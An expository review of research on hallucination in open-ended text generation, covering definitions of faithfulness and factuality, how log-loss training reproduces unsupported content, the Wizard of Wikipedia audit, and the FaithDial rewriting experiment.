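# Hallucination in open-ended text generation, where the input does not determine the output

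## What it means for an output not to follow from its input

In research on language models, hallucination usually means generated text that is false or that the model's input does not support. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of human writing. Much of the early research on hallucination concerned tasks whose output has to agree with the input, such as translating a sentence or summarizing an article. In open-ended tasks such as conversation and fiction, the input leaves much of the output undetermined. If a person asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, the model has to invent details that the request does not contain, such as the keeper's name, a quarrel and the weather.

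*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a favourable term for filling in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a coarse image. In text generation, it came to mean a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) follows its use from translations unrelated to the original, to unsupported statements in summaries, and then to almost any fluent statement that is factually wrong. These uses overlap only in part, because a claim that the input does not support may still be true. False statements are also sometimes wanted, as in a novel.

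### Source, target and entailment

The *source* is everything the model is given: the prompt, the conversation so far, and any accompanying documents. The *target* is the text the model learns to produce for that source, usually written by a person. A source *entails* a claim, meaning that the claim follows from it, if a typical reader of the source would conclude that the claim is most likely true. This standard is looser than logical entailment and allows paraphrases and ordinary inferences. A source entails a text if it entails every claim in the text. Claims that the source does not entail are *unsupported content*, whether they are true or false.

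One of Ji and colleagues' examples uses a news article about vaccines. The article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although clinical trials have begun. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2019 is entailed by the article, but one that adds that China has started its own COVID-19 trials is not, because the article doesn't mention China. Anyone with the article can check both summaries, and every claim in a good summary should be entailed by the source.

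If the input is a friend's question about the weekend, almost any useful reply (a hike, a film, a bad cold) is unsupported, because the question contains no information about the weekend. Nearly every sentence in a generated story is also unsupported by its input.

In *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) sort tasks by how much information the source holds compared with the output. In summarization, translation and the description of tables, the source holds at least as much information as the output. In dialogue, stories, essays and poems it holds less, so many outputs with different meanings can fit the same source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text".

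### Two replies about tennis

Ji and colleagues give another example, from a conversation about tennis. One person has praised Andy Murray and asked who the other likes best. The source also includes a sentence of background knowledge listing the "Big Four" of men's tennis: Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Murray.

One possible reply is "I like Roger Nadal the most!", which combines the names of two listed players into a person who does not exist. Ji and colleagues class this as an *intrinsic hallucination*, which is output that contradicts the source. Another reply names Djokovic and adds that he has played among the world's top ten singles players. The source neither confirms nor rules out the top-ten claim, so this is an *extrinsic hallucination*.

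Djokovic's place in the top ten is a fact, so the reply is true even though it goes beyond the source. The survey therefore distinguishes *faithful* output, which agrees with the source, from *factual* output, which agrees with the world. By its standard, the Djokovic reply is factual but not faithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the faithful answer is false. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", and *HalluLens* counts "Paris" as an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

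Neither standard applies well to the output "I like Djokovic". The source contains no preference for Djokovic, and the preference can't be checked against facts about the world unless the program actually has preferences about tennis players.

The terms have also changed meaning since 2022. Bang and colleagues, including Ji, now use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Their example is a model that describes the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows this newer usage. Under it, the Djokovic reply would probably not be a hallucination at all, since any large collection of web text has plenty about Djokovic's ranking. The newer sense suits questions of fact but is awkward for fiction, where it is not a defect to include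 a character who appears nowhere in the training data. From here on, this report uses "extrinsic" in the older sense, for claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Liu and colleagues instead define hallucination relative to a "reference world" that determines what is true for each task. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on factual questions might not. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a model hallucinates only when at least one of its claims is *false* in the reference world. A claim whose truth is unknown there does not count. This would exclude much of what Ji and colleagues call extrinsic hallucination, including most of what a novelist adds to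 a premise.

Whether unsupported content is unwanted depends on the task, and researchers do not fully agree even about summaries. Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance for it in summaries and table descriptions, but more in dialogue, where a reply should also keep the user interested. Maynez and colleagues accept additions to a summary if they are true and improve it, as when a sports reporter adds context from knowledge of the game. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), creative writing and dialogue may even require additions, as long as they introduce no false facts. That condition suits conversation but not stories, because stories consist largely of invented events.

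### Why targets go beyond their sources

Training targets often contain information that is not in their sources, so a summarization model may learn to imitate summaries that don't follow from their articles. Ji and colleagues give two reasons why targets contain this extra information.

One is *heuristic data collection*. Writing hundreds of thousands of targets by hand is expensive, so researchers pair up existing texts and hope that they match. WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write short biographies, uses the fact box of a Wikipedia article as the source and the article's first sentence as the target, but Wikipedia's editors did not write the sentence to summarise the box. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found that 62% of the first sentences they checked contained information that was not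 in the box. For instance, the box for the drummer Michael Dahlquist gives his dates, birthplace and instrument, while the sentence also names his band, Silkworm.

The 62% figure comes from majority votes among three crowd workers per pair. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), because they differed on what a reader can reasonably infer from a table. One extra detail was enough to make a sentence fail, so the share of unsupported *words* must be much lower. Still, the mismatch was large enough to affect a separate comparison, where workers told to count any addition against a text, even a true one, preferred the best model's sentences to the human-written targets.

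Better data collection could fix much of this. An editor could delete "Silkworm" from the target or add the band to the infobox without changing the task.

The other reason is *innate divergence*, a mismatch that comes from the nature of tasks that value diverse output. In open-domain conversation (conversation on any subject), Ji and colleagues consider it acceptable for a system to chat, give an opinion, or bring in a relevant fact that is not in the source, because this makes the conversation more varied and engaging. Deleting such material from the targets would change the task. Ji and colleagues say this feature of the data leads to "inevitable extrinsic hallucinations".

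They cite no study for that sentence, and "inevitable" could mean more than one thing. Good targets for an open-ended task will contain unsupported content almost by definition. The claim that every model trained on them must produce such content is much stronger, and the claim that this content must include falsehoods is stronger still. Nine cases, from dialogue datasets and mathematical proofs to story writing and invented scientific concepts, test how much of the claim holds.

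Some direct evidence links mismatch to error, though it is weaker than it looks. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) sorted test items from three table- and data-description datasets into five groups by how far the target departed from the source. In all six models, factual consistency fell as the departure grew, and within each model family the larger model did better. But their scores mostly compared the output with the target, not the source. A model given only the source cannot guess the extra facts in a divergent target, so part of the fall comes from the measurement itself. Mismatch also cannot fully explain hallucination. Ji and colleagues point to work in which models still hallucinated after training on data with very little divergence, and list other causes, such as a poor internal representation of the source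 and a preference for facts memorised earlier over facts in the input.

### What training rewards

How does a mismatch in the targets get into the model? The standard method is *maximum-likelihood training*, which adjusts the model so that it gives the highest possible probability to the training targets. In practice the training program minimises an equivalent quantity, the log loss. If $p(y)$ is the share of targets that consist of reply $y$, and $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to that reply, the loss is

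$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln q(y).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 if the model gave the target a probability of 100%, 2.30 nats at 10%, and 4.61 nats at 1%.

Suppose many people answer the same question about tennis. Of their replies, 40% are the same faithful sentence, which restates the background knowledge. The other 60% are split evenly among six different replies, 10% each, and all six contain an unsupported claim. Three models could respond to these data as follows.

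| Model | Probability of the faithful reply | Probability of each unsupported reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 40% | 10% | 1.75 nats |
| Mostly faithful | 94% | 1% | 2.79 nats |
| Always faithful | 100% | 0% | infinite |

For the matching model the sum is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.6 × 2.303, or about 1.75. For the mostly faithful model it is 0.4 × 0.062 + 0.6 × 4.605, or about 2.79. The faithful reply adds about 0.34 nats less to the mostly faithful model's sum, but the other replies add about 1.38 nats more. Training therefore pushes this model back towards the data, and the push stops only when its probabilities equal the shares, where the loss is lowest. Such a model is *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in its training data.

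The formula uses only how often each reply occurs, not whether it is true or supported by the source. The result would therefore be the same whether the six unsupported replies were all true or all false.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, make this argument in general form. Log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to even one target, so the model must give some probability to everything in the data, including mistakes. They classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news texts, and found that 35% required facts absent from the accompanying text. In one headline, Microsoft releases software on "Thursday", a day not mentioned in the text. They argue that a model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability there must also invent dates for other articles.

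Maynez and colleagues trained four systems to summarise BBC articles, using each article's introductory sentence as the target summary. Three annotators then checked the journalists' sentences and the systems' summaries for 500 articles. All three marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries, depending on the system. The loss calculation would lead one to expect such similar figures, though the closeness may be partly luck, since the systems contradicted their sources more than twice as often as the journalists did. The journalists' additions were presumably correct, though nobody checked, while over 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were wrong. The models had learned to add names and dates but lacked the knowledge that lets a journalist add the right ones. These were small models by current standards, and the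 one with the most prior training on general text also had the most true additions, so the 90% figure should not be applied to later systems.

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy is to train on all the data for a while and then ignore the targets with the highest loss. In their data, these were mostly headlines that needed new facts, which had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for entailed ones. The resulting summaries matched human ones in ratings of factual accuracy. In the tennis example, the calibrated model has a loss of 2.30 nats on each unsupported reply and 0.92 on the faithful one, so ignoring the 60% of targets with the highest loss would leave a chatbot with only the faithful reply. It would lose its *breadth*, the range of valid outputs that a model can produce. Breadth matters little for writing headlines, but it might be most of a conversation partner's value.

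The faithful models also score worse than the matching model under a different measure of loss. Kang and Hashimoto discuss a measure based on how well an ideal judge could tell the model's outputs from human ones, ranging from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1. By that measure, the always faithful model scores 0.6 instead of infinity, but the matching model still scores a perfect 0. A bounded measure protects against a few bad targets in a large set, but here most of the targets are unsupported.

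The calibrated model does not have to give an unsupported reply, because its output also depends on *decoding*, the rule that picks words from its probabilities. The faithful reply is still the most likely, at 40% against 10% for each of the others. A rule that always chose the most likely complete reply would always give the faithful one. Drawing replies at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do to avoid dull text, would give an unsupported reply 60% of the time.

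That escape depends on how the example is set up. Models choose a reply word by word. If all six unsupported replies began with "I" and the faithful one with "The", then "I" would be the most likely first word, at 60%, and a rule that took the most likely word at each step would rule out the faithful reply at the first word. The example also has all the faithful people use the same sentence. If they had phrased it in forty different ways, with 1% each, every unsupported reply would have been more likely than any faithful one. Researchers have counted how often human replies stay within their source in Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker had Wikipedia passages to draw on.

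## Unsupported replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues

Wizard of Wikipedia consists of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, with about 202,000 turns in total. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) say they collected it because they knew of no public dataset large enough to train a program to chat knowledgeably about any subject. The conversations cover 1,365 topics, including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

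In each conversation, one worker (the "apprentice") plays a curious learner and the other (the "wizard") plays someone who knows the subject. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program shows the wizard passages from Wikipedia, about 61 sentences on average, that the apprentice can't see. The wizard clicks on the sentence most relevant to the reply they have in mind, or on "no sentence used", then types the reply. A model trained on these data takes the wizard's place. Its source is the conversation so far plus a Wikipedia sentence, and its target is whatever the wizard typed.

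The instructions gave wizards a lot of freedom. They told wizards to imagine that they had just met someone curious and were eager to discuss a topic with them. Wizards were to write a relevant reply rather than parrot the Wikipedia text, and to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way where possible. As Dinan and colleagues describe them, the instructions did not ask wizards to leave out opinions, memories or facts from elsewhere. In one sample conversation with an apprentice who is a lifeguard, the wizard passes on a fact from Wikipedia, that lifeguards in some places also carry out mountain rescues. The wizard later admits to not being a strong swimmer, which is an ordinary thing to say to a lifeguard, though no encyclopedia could support it.

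Dinan and colleagues also had people chat with a model or another person and rate from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. On topics that appeared in the training data, human partners averaged 4.13 and the best model 3.43. The human partners' words overlapped less with the topic's Wikipedia page than those of any model tested, so their higher ratings did not come from quoting more of Wikipedia.

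### The 2022 audit of human replies

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied whether conversational models hallucinate because of their training data or because of flaws in the models. They drew 200 wizard replies at random from the training set, and two students with a background in linguistics compared each reply with the Wikipedia sentence the wizard had selected. The sample left out turns where the wizard had selected no sentence, which probably contain plenty of unsupported content too.

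The labels came mostly from BEGIN, a benchmark for testing automatic measures of whether a reply is supported. *TRUE* (2022) describes BEGIN's original labels as entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic and generic. In the final version, described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) merged contradiction, hallucination and off-topic into a single "not attributable" label, because they found in a pilot study that the boundaries between them were hard to define. They kept generic replies such as "Hello there!" separate because a greeting or an admission of ignorance does less harm than a misleading claim.

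For the audit, the linguists used five labels:

- *Entailment*: the Wikipedia sentence supports everything in the reply.
- *Hallucination*: the sentence does not support the reply, even if the reply is true.
- *Partial hallucination*: the sentence supports part of the reply but not the rest.
- *Generic*: the reply is vague and conveys no facts, like "Sounds good".
- *Uncooperative*: the sentence supports the reply, but the reply does not fit the conversation. One apprentice mentions being unable to find a job and asks what the wizard does for a living. The wizard responds with a definition of marketing.

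This test is strict because the audit treats only part of what the wizard had to work from as the source. A wizard can fail it by repeating something the apprentice has just said, or by drawing on one of the other 60 or so sentences on the screen.

The two linguists judged 19.7% of the replies wholly unsupported and 42.3% partly unsupported, for a total of 62.0%. They judged another 24.1% entailed and cooperative, 8.5% uncooperative, and the remaining 5% or so generic. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.89.

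Dziri and colleagues then paid four crowdworkers to label 4,000 more replies from the training set. The workers had passed a 14-question test and a trial round. They found unsupported content in 74.4% of the replies. In a separate check, three workers judged the same 500 replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75.

Dziri and colleagues treat the second figure as confirmation of the first. It confirms that most replies contain something unsupported, but the 12-point gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 200 replies is only about 7 points. The crowdworkers probably used a different standard from the linguists. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) reports that just 15.6% of human replies were fully supported, in a sample from the test set restricted to turns that followed a question. Dziri (2023), in *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful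 Conversational Models*, mentions a later check that put the faithful share at 20.9%. In the linguists' sample it was 32.7%, counting the uncooperative replies. Supported replies are a minority in every count, but their share depends on the judges and the sample.

The linguists also labelled 200 replies from each of two similar datasets. In CMU-DoG, crowdworkers discuss films using sections of Wikipedia articles. In TopicalChat, they discuss a range of subjects using Wikipedia, news articles and facts from the discussion site Reddit. The unsupported share was 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat. (The paper's text compares 61.4% for CMU-DoG with 63.9% for TopicalChat, but the 61.4% leaves out partly unsupported replies.) Speakers in these datasets had much more text to draw on, 215 and 300 words on average against 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia, but went beyond it about as often.

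### What the workers added

The linguists also labeled each reply's role in the conversation. They used a linguistic coding scheme in which *disclosure* means revealing one's own opinions, feelings or experiences, and *edification* means giving objective information. Disclosure made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat.

In one Wizard of Wikipedia example, the selected sentence explains how time-travel stories work, and the wizard replies by naming a Harry Potter film as a favourite version of time travel. In a CMU-DoG example, a speaker adds an outside fact, that Justin Timberlake is in *The Social Network*. This is true, but the supplied text does not name him.

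If personal disclosure is equally common in wholly and partly unsupported replies, then about 32% of all the sampled Wizard of Wikipedia replies were unsupported because they disclosed something personal, and about 30% for some other reason. The 30% includes outside facts, irrelevant questions, and acknowledgements of claims that the sentence does not support. The abstract of Dziri and colleagues' paper describes hallucination as producing "factually invalid statements", but they did not check whether the outside facts were true, so the unsupported 62% could contain very few false claims or a great many.

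Much of this mismatch is innate divergence, in Ji and colleagues' sense, because wizards were supposed to be engaging. The outside facts are a mixed case, since stricter rules for data collection could have banned them and still allowed a conversation, though with a more limited partner.

### What the trained models produced

Dziri and colleagues next trained three models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, on each dataset. GPT-2 is a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. DoHA processes the document and the conversation separately to make better use of the document. CTRL is GPT-2 with control codes, which are extra inputs that steer it towards supported and impersonal replies. The same two linguists judged the models' replies to 200 test items from each dataset. The table below shows the results for Wizard of Wikipedia. The remaining replies in each row were generic.

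| Replies by | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Unsupported in total | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The paper's text mistakenly gives GPT-2's rise in full hallucination as 19.2%, which is actually the percentage-point rise in the total, from 62.0% to 81.2%. Wholly unsupported replies rose by 46.3 points, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partly unsupported ones fell by 27. The human wizards usually combined a fact from the sentence they were given with something of their own, whereas GPT-2 mostly left out the fact. Asked about cinematography and given a sentence that defines it, GPT-2 produced the claim "I've been doing the art of photography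 for over 15 years now".

CTRL avoided unsupported content largely by failing to take part in the conversation. Its share of unsupported replies was 26 points lower than the human wizards', but its share of uncooperative replies was 33.5 points higher. Most of the uncooperative replies copied much or all of the Wikipedia sentence, whether or not it suited the conversation. The share of replies that were both supported and cooperative was 19.5%, slightly lower than the wizards' 24.1%.

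That drop may not be typical of control codes. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) designed the method and, in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, asked people to rate the relevance of replies from 1 to 5. Adding the codes to T5, a language model from Google, lowered its average rating only from 4.84 to 4.66. Dziri and colleagues had to write their own version, on top of GPT-2, because the original source code was not public.

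On the other two datasets CTRL did not reduce unsupported content at all.

| Unsupported in total | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

From these figures, Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify hallucination, even those designed to prevent it, with CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia as the only exception. This conclusion seems too strong. With about 200 replies in each sample, chance could easily produce gaps of up to 9 points. GPT-2's three increases and DoHA's on TopicalChat are well above that. But DoHA's other two increases are 6 or 6.5 points, and CTRL's are 0.5 and 1.3, so these four are not good evidence of amplification.

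A larger set of labels shows a similar overall rate of unsupported replies. For BEGIN, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues collected 12,288 replies from four models trained on the same three datasets, and annotators judged about 70% of them not attributable. For a version of CTRL built on T5, the share was 30.8% across the three datasets, far lower than the GPT-2 version's results on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat would suggest. The underlying model may matter a great deal, though the annotators also differed.

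### Why copying the data would not give 81%

If a model matched Wizard of Wikipedia perfectly, as maximum-likelihood training pushes it to do, and sampled replies in proportion to their probabilities, it would produce unsupported replies as often as people do for any given source. Averaged over the same sources, its rate would be 62%. The data can therefore explain why GPT-2 produces so many unsupported replies, but not why its rate is 19 points higher than people's. Either the model's probabilities differ from the data, the decoding rule distorts them, or the comparison is uneven.

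The comparison is somewhat uneven because the human replies came from the training set and the models' replies from the test set, although the caption of the paper's table describes everything as test data. Part of the test set covers topics that never occur in training, and a model might make less use of the Wikipedia sentence when the topic is unfamiliar. Human wizards might also have gone beyond their sentences more often in the test conversations. Dziri and colleagues did not label any human replies from the test set, so their figures can't show whether either difference affected the comparison.

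*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* does compare people and models on the same test set, and its results show the opposite pattern. Annotators found 15.6% of the human replies fully supported, against 39.8% of the replies from T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia without any special controls. By this measure, T5 went beyond its source less often than the people whose replies it was trained on. To avoid small talk, the researchers sampled only turns that followed a question, so the result may not hold for whole conversations.

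The difference between T5 and GPT-2 does not fully explain this. Rashkin and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate how many replies the Wikipedia sentence entailed, and got 23% for the human replies in the training set and 34% for GPT-2 without control codes. However, the share of replies in the first person was slightly higher for GPT-2, at about 49% against 44%. A classifier is a cruder measure than the judgments of two linguists, and the two teams trained GPT-2 differently. Still, amplification seems to depend on the model and the conditions, rather than being a general consequence of training on these dialogues.

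Dziri and colleagues suggest four possible causes of the rise and leave testing them to future work. Dziri's thesis, a year later, repeats the suggestions without testing them.

One explanation is *exposure bias*. During training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words that a person wrote. During generation, it predicts from its own earlier words instead, so an early departure from the source can lead to more. For example, if a reply opens with a claim to be studying cinematography, a claim of fifteen years of experience is a natural continuation.

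Another explanation is that maximum-likelihood training is fragile when the data are noisy, a problem Kang and Hashimoto described for headlines. This alone explains why a model would copy unsupported content, but not why it would produce such content more often than people do. To explain the excess, we would also have to assume that an imperfect model assigns some probability to replies no person would give, and that most of those replies are unsupported. That is plausible, but Dziri and colleagues do not show it.

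They also suspect that a model given a relevant fact often assigns the highest probability to the correct reply, but that random sampling during decoding then picks another. This would explain why sampling does worse than always choosing the most likely reply, but not why it does worse than people. If the model's probabilities matched how often people give each reply, sampling in exact proportion to them would produce unsupported replies at the human rate.

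However, the models did not sample words in exact proportion to their probability. They used *nucleus sampling*, which at each step draws only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them to reach a set share of the probability (here 60%). In the version of the tennis example where all six unsupported replies begin with "I", that word reaches the 60% threshold alone. Nucleus sampling then discards the faithful reply's "The", and every reply is unsupported, even though the model matches the data perfectly. If the faithful reply had 60% of the probability instead, every reply would be faithful. This kind of rule exaggerates whichever opening is more common. It is unknown whether this happened in the audit, but running the same models with different thresholds would be an easy test.

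The last suggestion is that the models reproduce patterns from the internet text they were trained on before these dialogues. The type of content they added is compatible with this. GPT-2 and DoHA mostly added disclosure, and more of it than the human speakers did, and people often talk about themselves in web text. But the dialogues also contain a lot of disclosure, so separating the two influences would require training a model on the dialogues alone.

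Dziri and colleagues also say that hallucination patterns seem easier to learn than entailment, which fits the results reasonably well. To produce a supported reply, a model has to find the relevant part of the sentence and reword it to suit the conversation, but it can use an unsupported reply such as "I love that film" for almost any film.

### The objection about opinions

In all these figures, "I love that film" counts as a hallucination. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues object to this in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* (2024), because the workers were told to give engaging replies, and opinions and feelings help keep a conversation going. They argue that a system should set aside the sentences that need no fact-checking before it checks the rest.

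To measure how much that would exclude, they split wizard replies into sentences and had three crowdworkers classify each one. They kept the 1,317 sentences on which at least two workers agreed. Of these, 41.0% were subjective (opinions, feelings, personal experiences), 10.7% expressed agreement or similar feedback, and 8.4% were suggestions or advice. The remaining 39.9% gave objective information, so on this account about 60% of the sentences need no factual judgment.

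A small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, separated the two groups with 88% accuracy after training on 1,000 of the sentences. Putting every sentence in the "no judgment needed" group would have scored about 59%. Some of the model's mistakes were on sentences that are hard to classify. One begins "I don't know", states that "bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world", and ends with a guess about supply. Another describes how quickly the speaker's back pain usually improves, which is a personal experience that a reader might also take as medical information. Kamei and colleagues did not build the filter into a chatbot, so they don't know whether it would keep conversations both accurate and lively.

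Some recent methods that use a language model to judge other models' output make a similar allowance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs the judge not to reject a free-form answer "merely for lacking citations or for expressing opinions", but to reject a summary for any unsupported factual claim. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses two prompts. The first checks for claims that conflict with known facts and does not penalize a claim for being unsupported or subjective. The second checks for fabrication and does penalize factual claims that nobody can verify.

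Whether the objection succeeds depends on the system's purpose. Rashkin and colleagues want a system that informs people and shares only what its document supports, and they explicitly rule out invented personal traits such as a love of dogs. Wizard of Wikipedia is poor training material for that purpose, and the audit was right to warn against it. Dinan and colleagues had in mind an engaging partner, which is expected to offer opinions. The objection is also weaker for experiences than for opinions. One wizard wrote of having parents from Kentucky, and that claim is true or false even if no one else can check it.

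Despite the objection, the audit's 62% is still valid as the share of replies that go beyond one Wikipedia sentence, but not as an error rate or as evidence that the dialogues are bad conversations. The claim that models amplify hallucination is also much weaker if it means that they state more falsehoods than people do, because GPT-2 and DoHA mainly added disclosure, and no one checked the outside facts in either the human replies or the models'.

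The finding that the models used their source less than the human wizards did is more robust. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 75% of the human replies were fully or partly supported, meaning that they passed on something from the selected sentence, compared with 49% for DoHA and 31% for GPT-2. Opinions don't explain this gap, because the wizards also gave many opinions and still included the fact.

If anything, the objection makes CTRL look worse. Its unsupported content was mainly objective claims, because its training had steered it away from the first person. If only unsupported facts count, the crowdworkers' figure falls to 30% at most on the rough estimate above, while CTRL's stays fairly close to 36%. By that measure, CTRL may have been no more reliable than the crowdworkers, and it was a much worse conversation partner.

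## Rewriting the dialogues: FaithDial and other repairs

The audit could not determine how much of the models' unsupported content came from their training dialogues. A more direct test is to change the dialogues, retrain the same model and compare the results. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) did this in *FaithDial*. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite the wizards' replies in Wizard of Wikipedia so that each reply followed from the selected Wikipedia sentence.

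This work dates from a time when researchers built chatbots by training small language models directly on a few thousand human conversations, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current assistants. It is still useful as evidence about what causes hallucination.

### How the workers edited the replies

In FaithDial the wizard is a bot that may take facts only from the Wikipedia sentence. Ten trained workers went through 5,649 conversations. They replaced unsupported information with information from the sentence, which they had to paraphrase. They added content to vague replies such as "That's nice" and reworked replies that ignored the other speaker. If the sentence did not answer a question, they had to write a reply that admitted not knowing the answer and offered something related from the sentence.

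The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' turns, some of which no longer made sense after the edits to the wizards' replies.

In one conversation, the apprentice would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. According to the Wikipedia sentence, a surfer rides on the forward or deep face of a wave. The original wizard wrote "I absolutely love to surf", called riding the forward face of a wave exhilarating, and asked about sharks nearby. In the edited reply, the wizard says that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and passes on the fact about the two faces of a wave.

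Strictly speaking, the edited reply also goes beyond the Wikipedia sentence, which defines surfing and mentions neither bots nor a fear of sharks. The fear comes from the conversation, and the bot comes from the role that Dziri and colleagues gave the wizard. They formally define faithfulness only in terms of the supplied knowledge, but in practice they let replies draw on slightly more than the audit did.

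Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful. A linguist examined 45 of the conversations and found that 48% contained something the bot could not answer from the sentence it was given. In those conversations, about a third of the bot's replies admitted ignorance in some form. Half of these admissions followed factual questions about the topic, and the rest followed personal questions or requests for an opinion.

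### What changed in the trained models

Dziri and colleagues trained one T5 model on the original dialogues and another on the edited ones, then had three people rate each of 200 replies from each model. Unsupported content appeared in 55.8% of the replies from the model trained on the originals and 23.2% of those from the model trained on the edited dialogues. The edited training set was only about a third the size of the original, so more data can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the replies in the original training data caused much of the hallucination.

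The remaining 23.2% is harder to attribute to the data. Only 5.6% of the edited replies in the check were unsupported, and a model that matched them perfectly would go beyond its source about that often, but T5 did so four times as often. By the same team's count, 71.4% of the wizards' replies in the original dialogues contained unsupported content, compared with 55.8% of the replies from T5 trained on those dialogues. Editing the dialogues therefore lowered T5's rate by much less than it lowered the rate in the data. Different judges may account for some of this difference. Even so, a good part of the 23.2% probably has another origin, such as facts memorised in earlier training or misreadings of the source sentence, and cleaner targets would not remove it.

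The best version added *contrastive training*, which also trains the model to tell faithful replies from corrupted ones. This version lowered the unsupported share to 19.9%. Raters judged 83.2% of its replies to 200 unanswerable questions appropriate, compared with 33.3% for a version of T5 trained on the original dialogues.

The team then tested the FaithDial-trained T5 on conversations from CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, two datasets it was not trained on, and compared it with versions trained on them. Raters scored cooperativeness (whether a reply fits the previous turn and tries to help) and engagingness from 1 to 4.

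| Test conversations | Training data | Unsupported | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 2.96 | 1.39 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 24.2% | 3.54 | 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 |

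Unsupported content fell by 20 points on CMU-DoG and 30 on TopicalChat, but the editing may not explain the whole drop. Moving from TopicalChat to FaithDial also changes the topics, the length of the sources and the speakers' style. The missing comparison is T5 trained on the unedited Wizard of Wikipedia and tested on the same two datasets. Without it, the figures show that the benefit carries over to other datasets, but not how large it is.

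### Were the faithful replies duller?

Removing material that went beyond the sources mostly raised engagingness ratings, even though people may add such material to keep a conversation lively. On FaithDial's own test set, T5's rating rose from 1.72 to 2.33 when it was trained on the edited replies, and to 2.60 with contrastive training. Dziri and colleagues write that engagingness fell on both CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, but their own figures show a rise on CMU-DoG.

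However, the raters scored engagingness only for replies they had already judged faithful. For T5 trained on the original dialogues, that was at most 42% of the replies. The opinions and anecdotes that might have made it good company never received a score. The experiment therefore compares two models' supported replies, and does not compare supported replies with unsupported ones. (The ratings also contain at least one error, an average of 0.92 on a scale that starts at 1.)

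The comparison does show that a reply can be both supported and engaging. In the original dialogues, 98.9% of the supported replies just gave information, because wizards who wanted to be sociable usually added something of their own. The FaithDial workers had to be sociable without adding unsupported content. Around a third of their supported replies asked a follow-up question, and a similar share expressed an opinion that the Wikipedia sentence could justify. Raters defined an engaging reply as one that prompts further replies and moves the conversation forward. A worker could do that without making any claim by asking a question such as "Have you ever watched people surf?"

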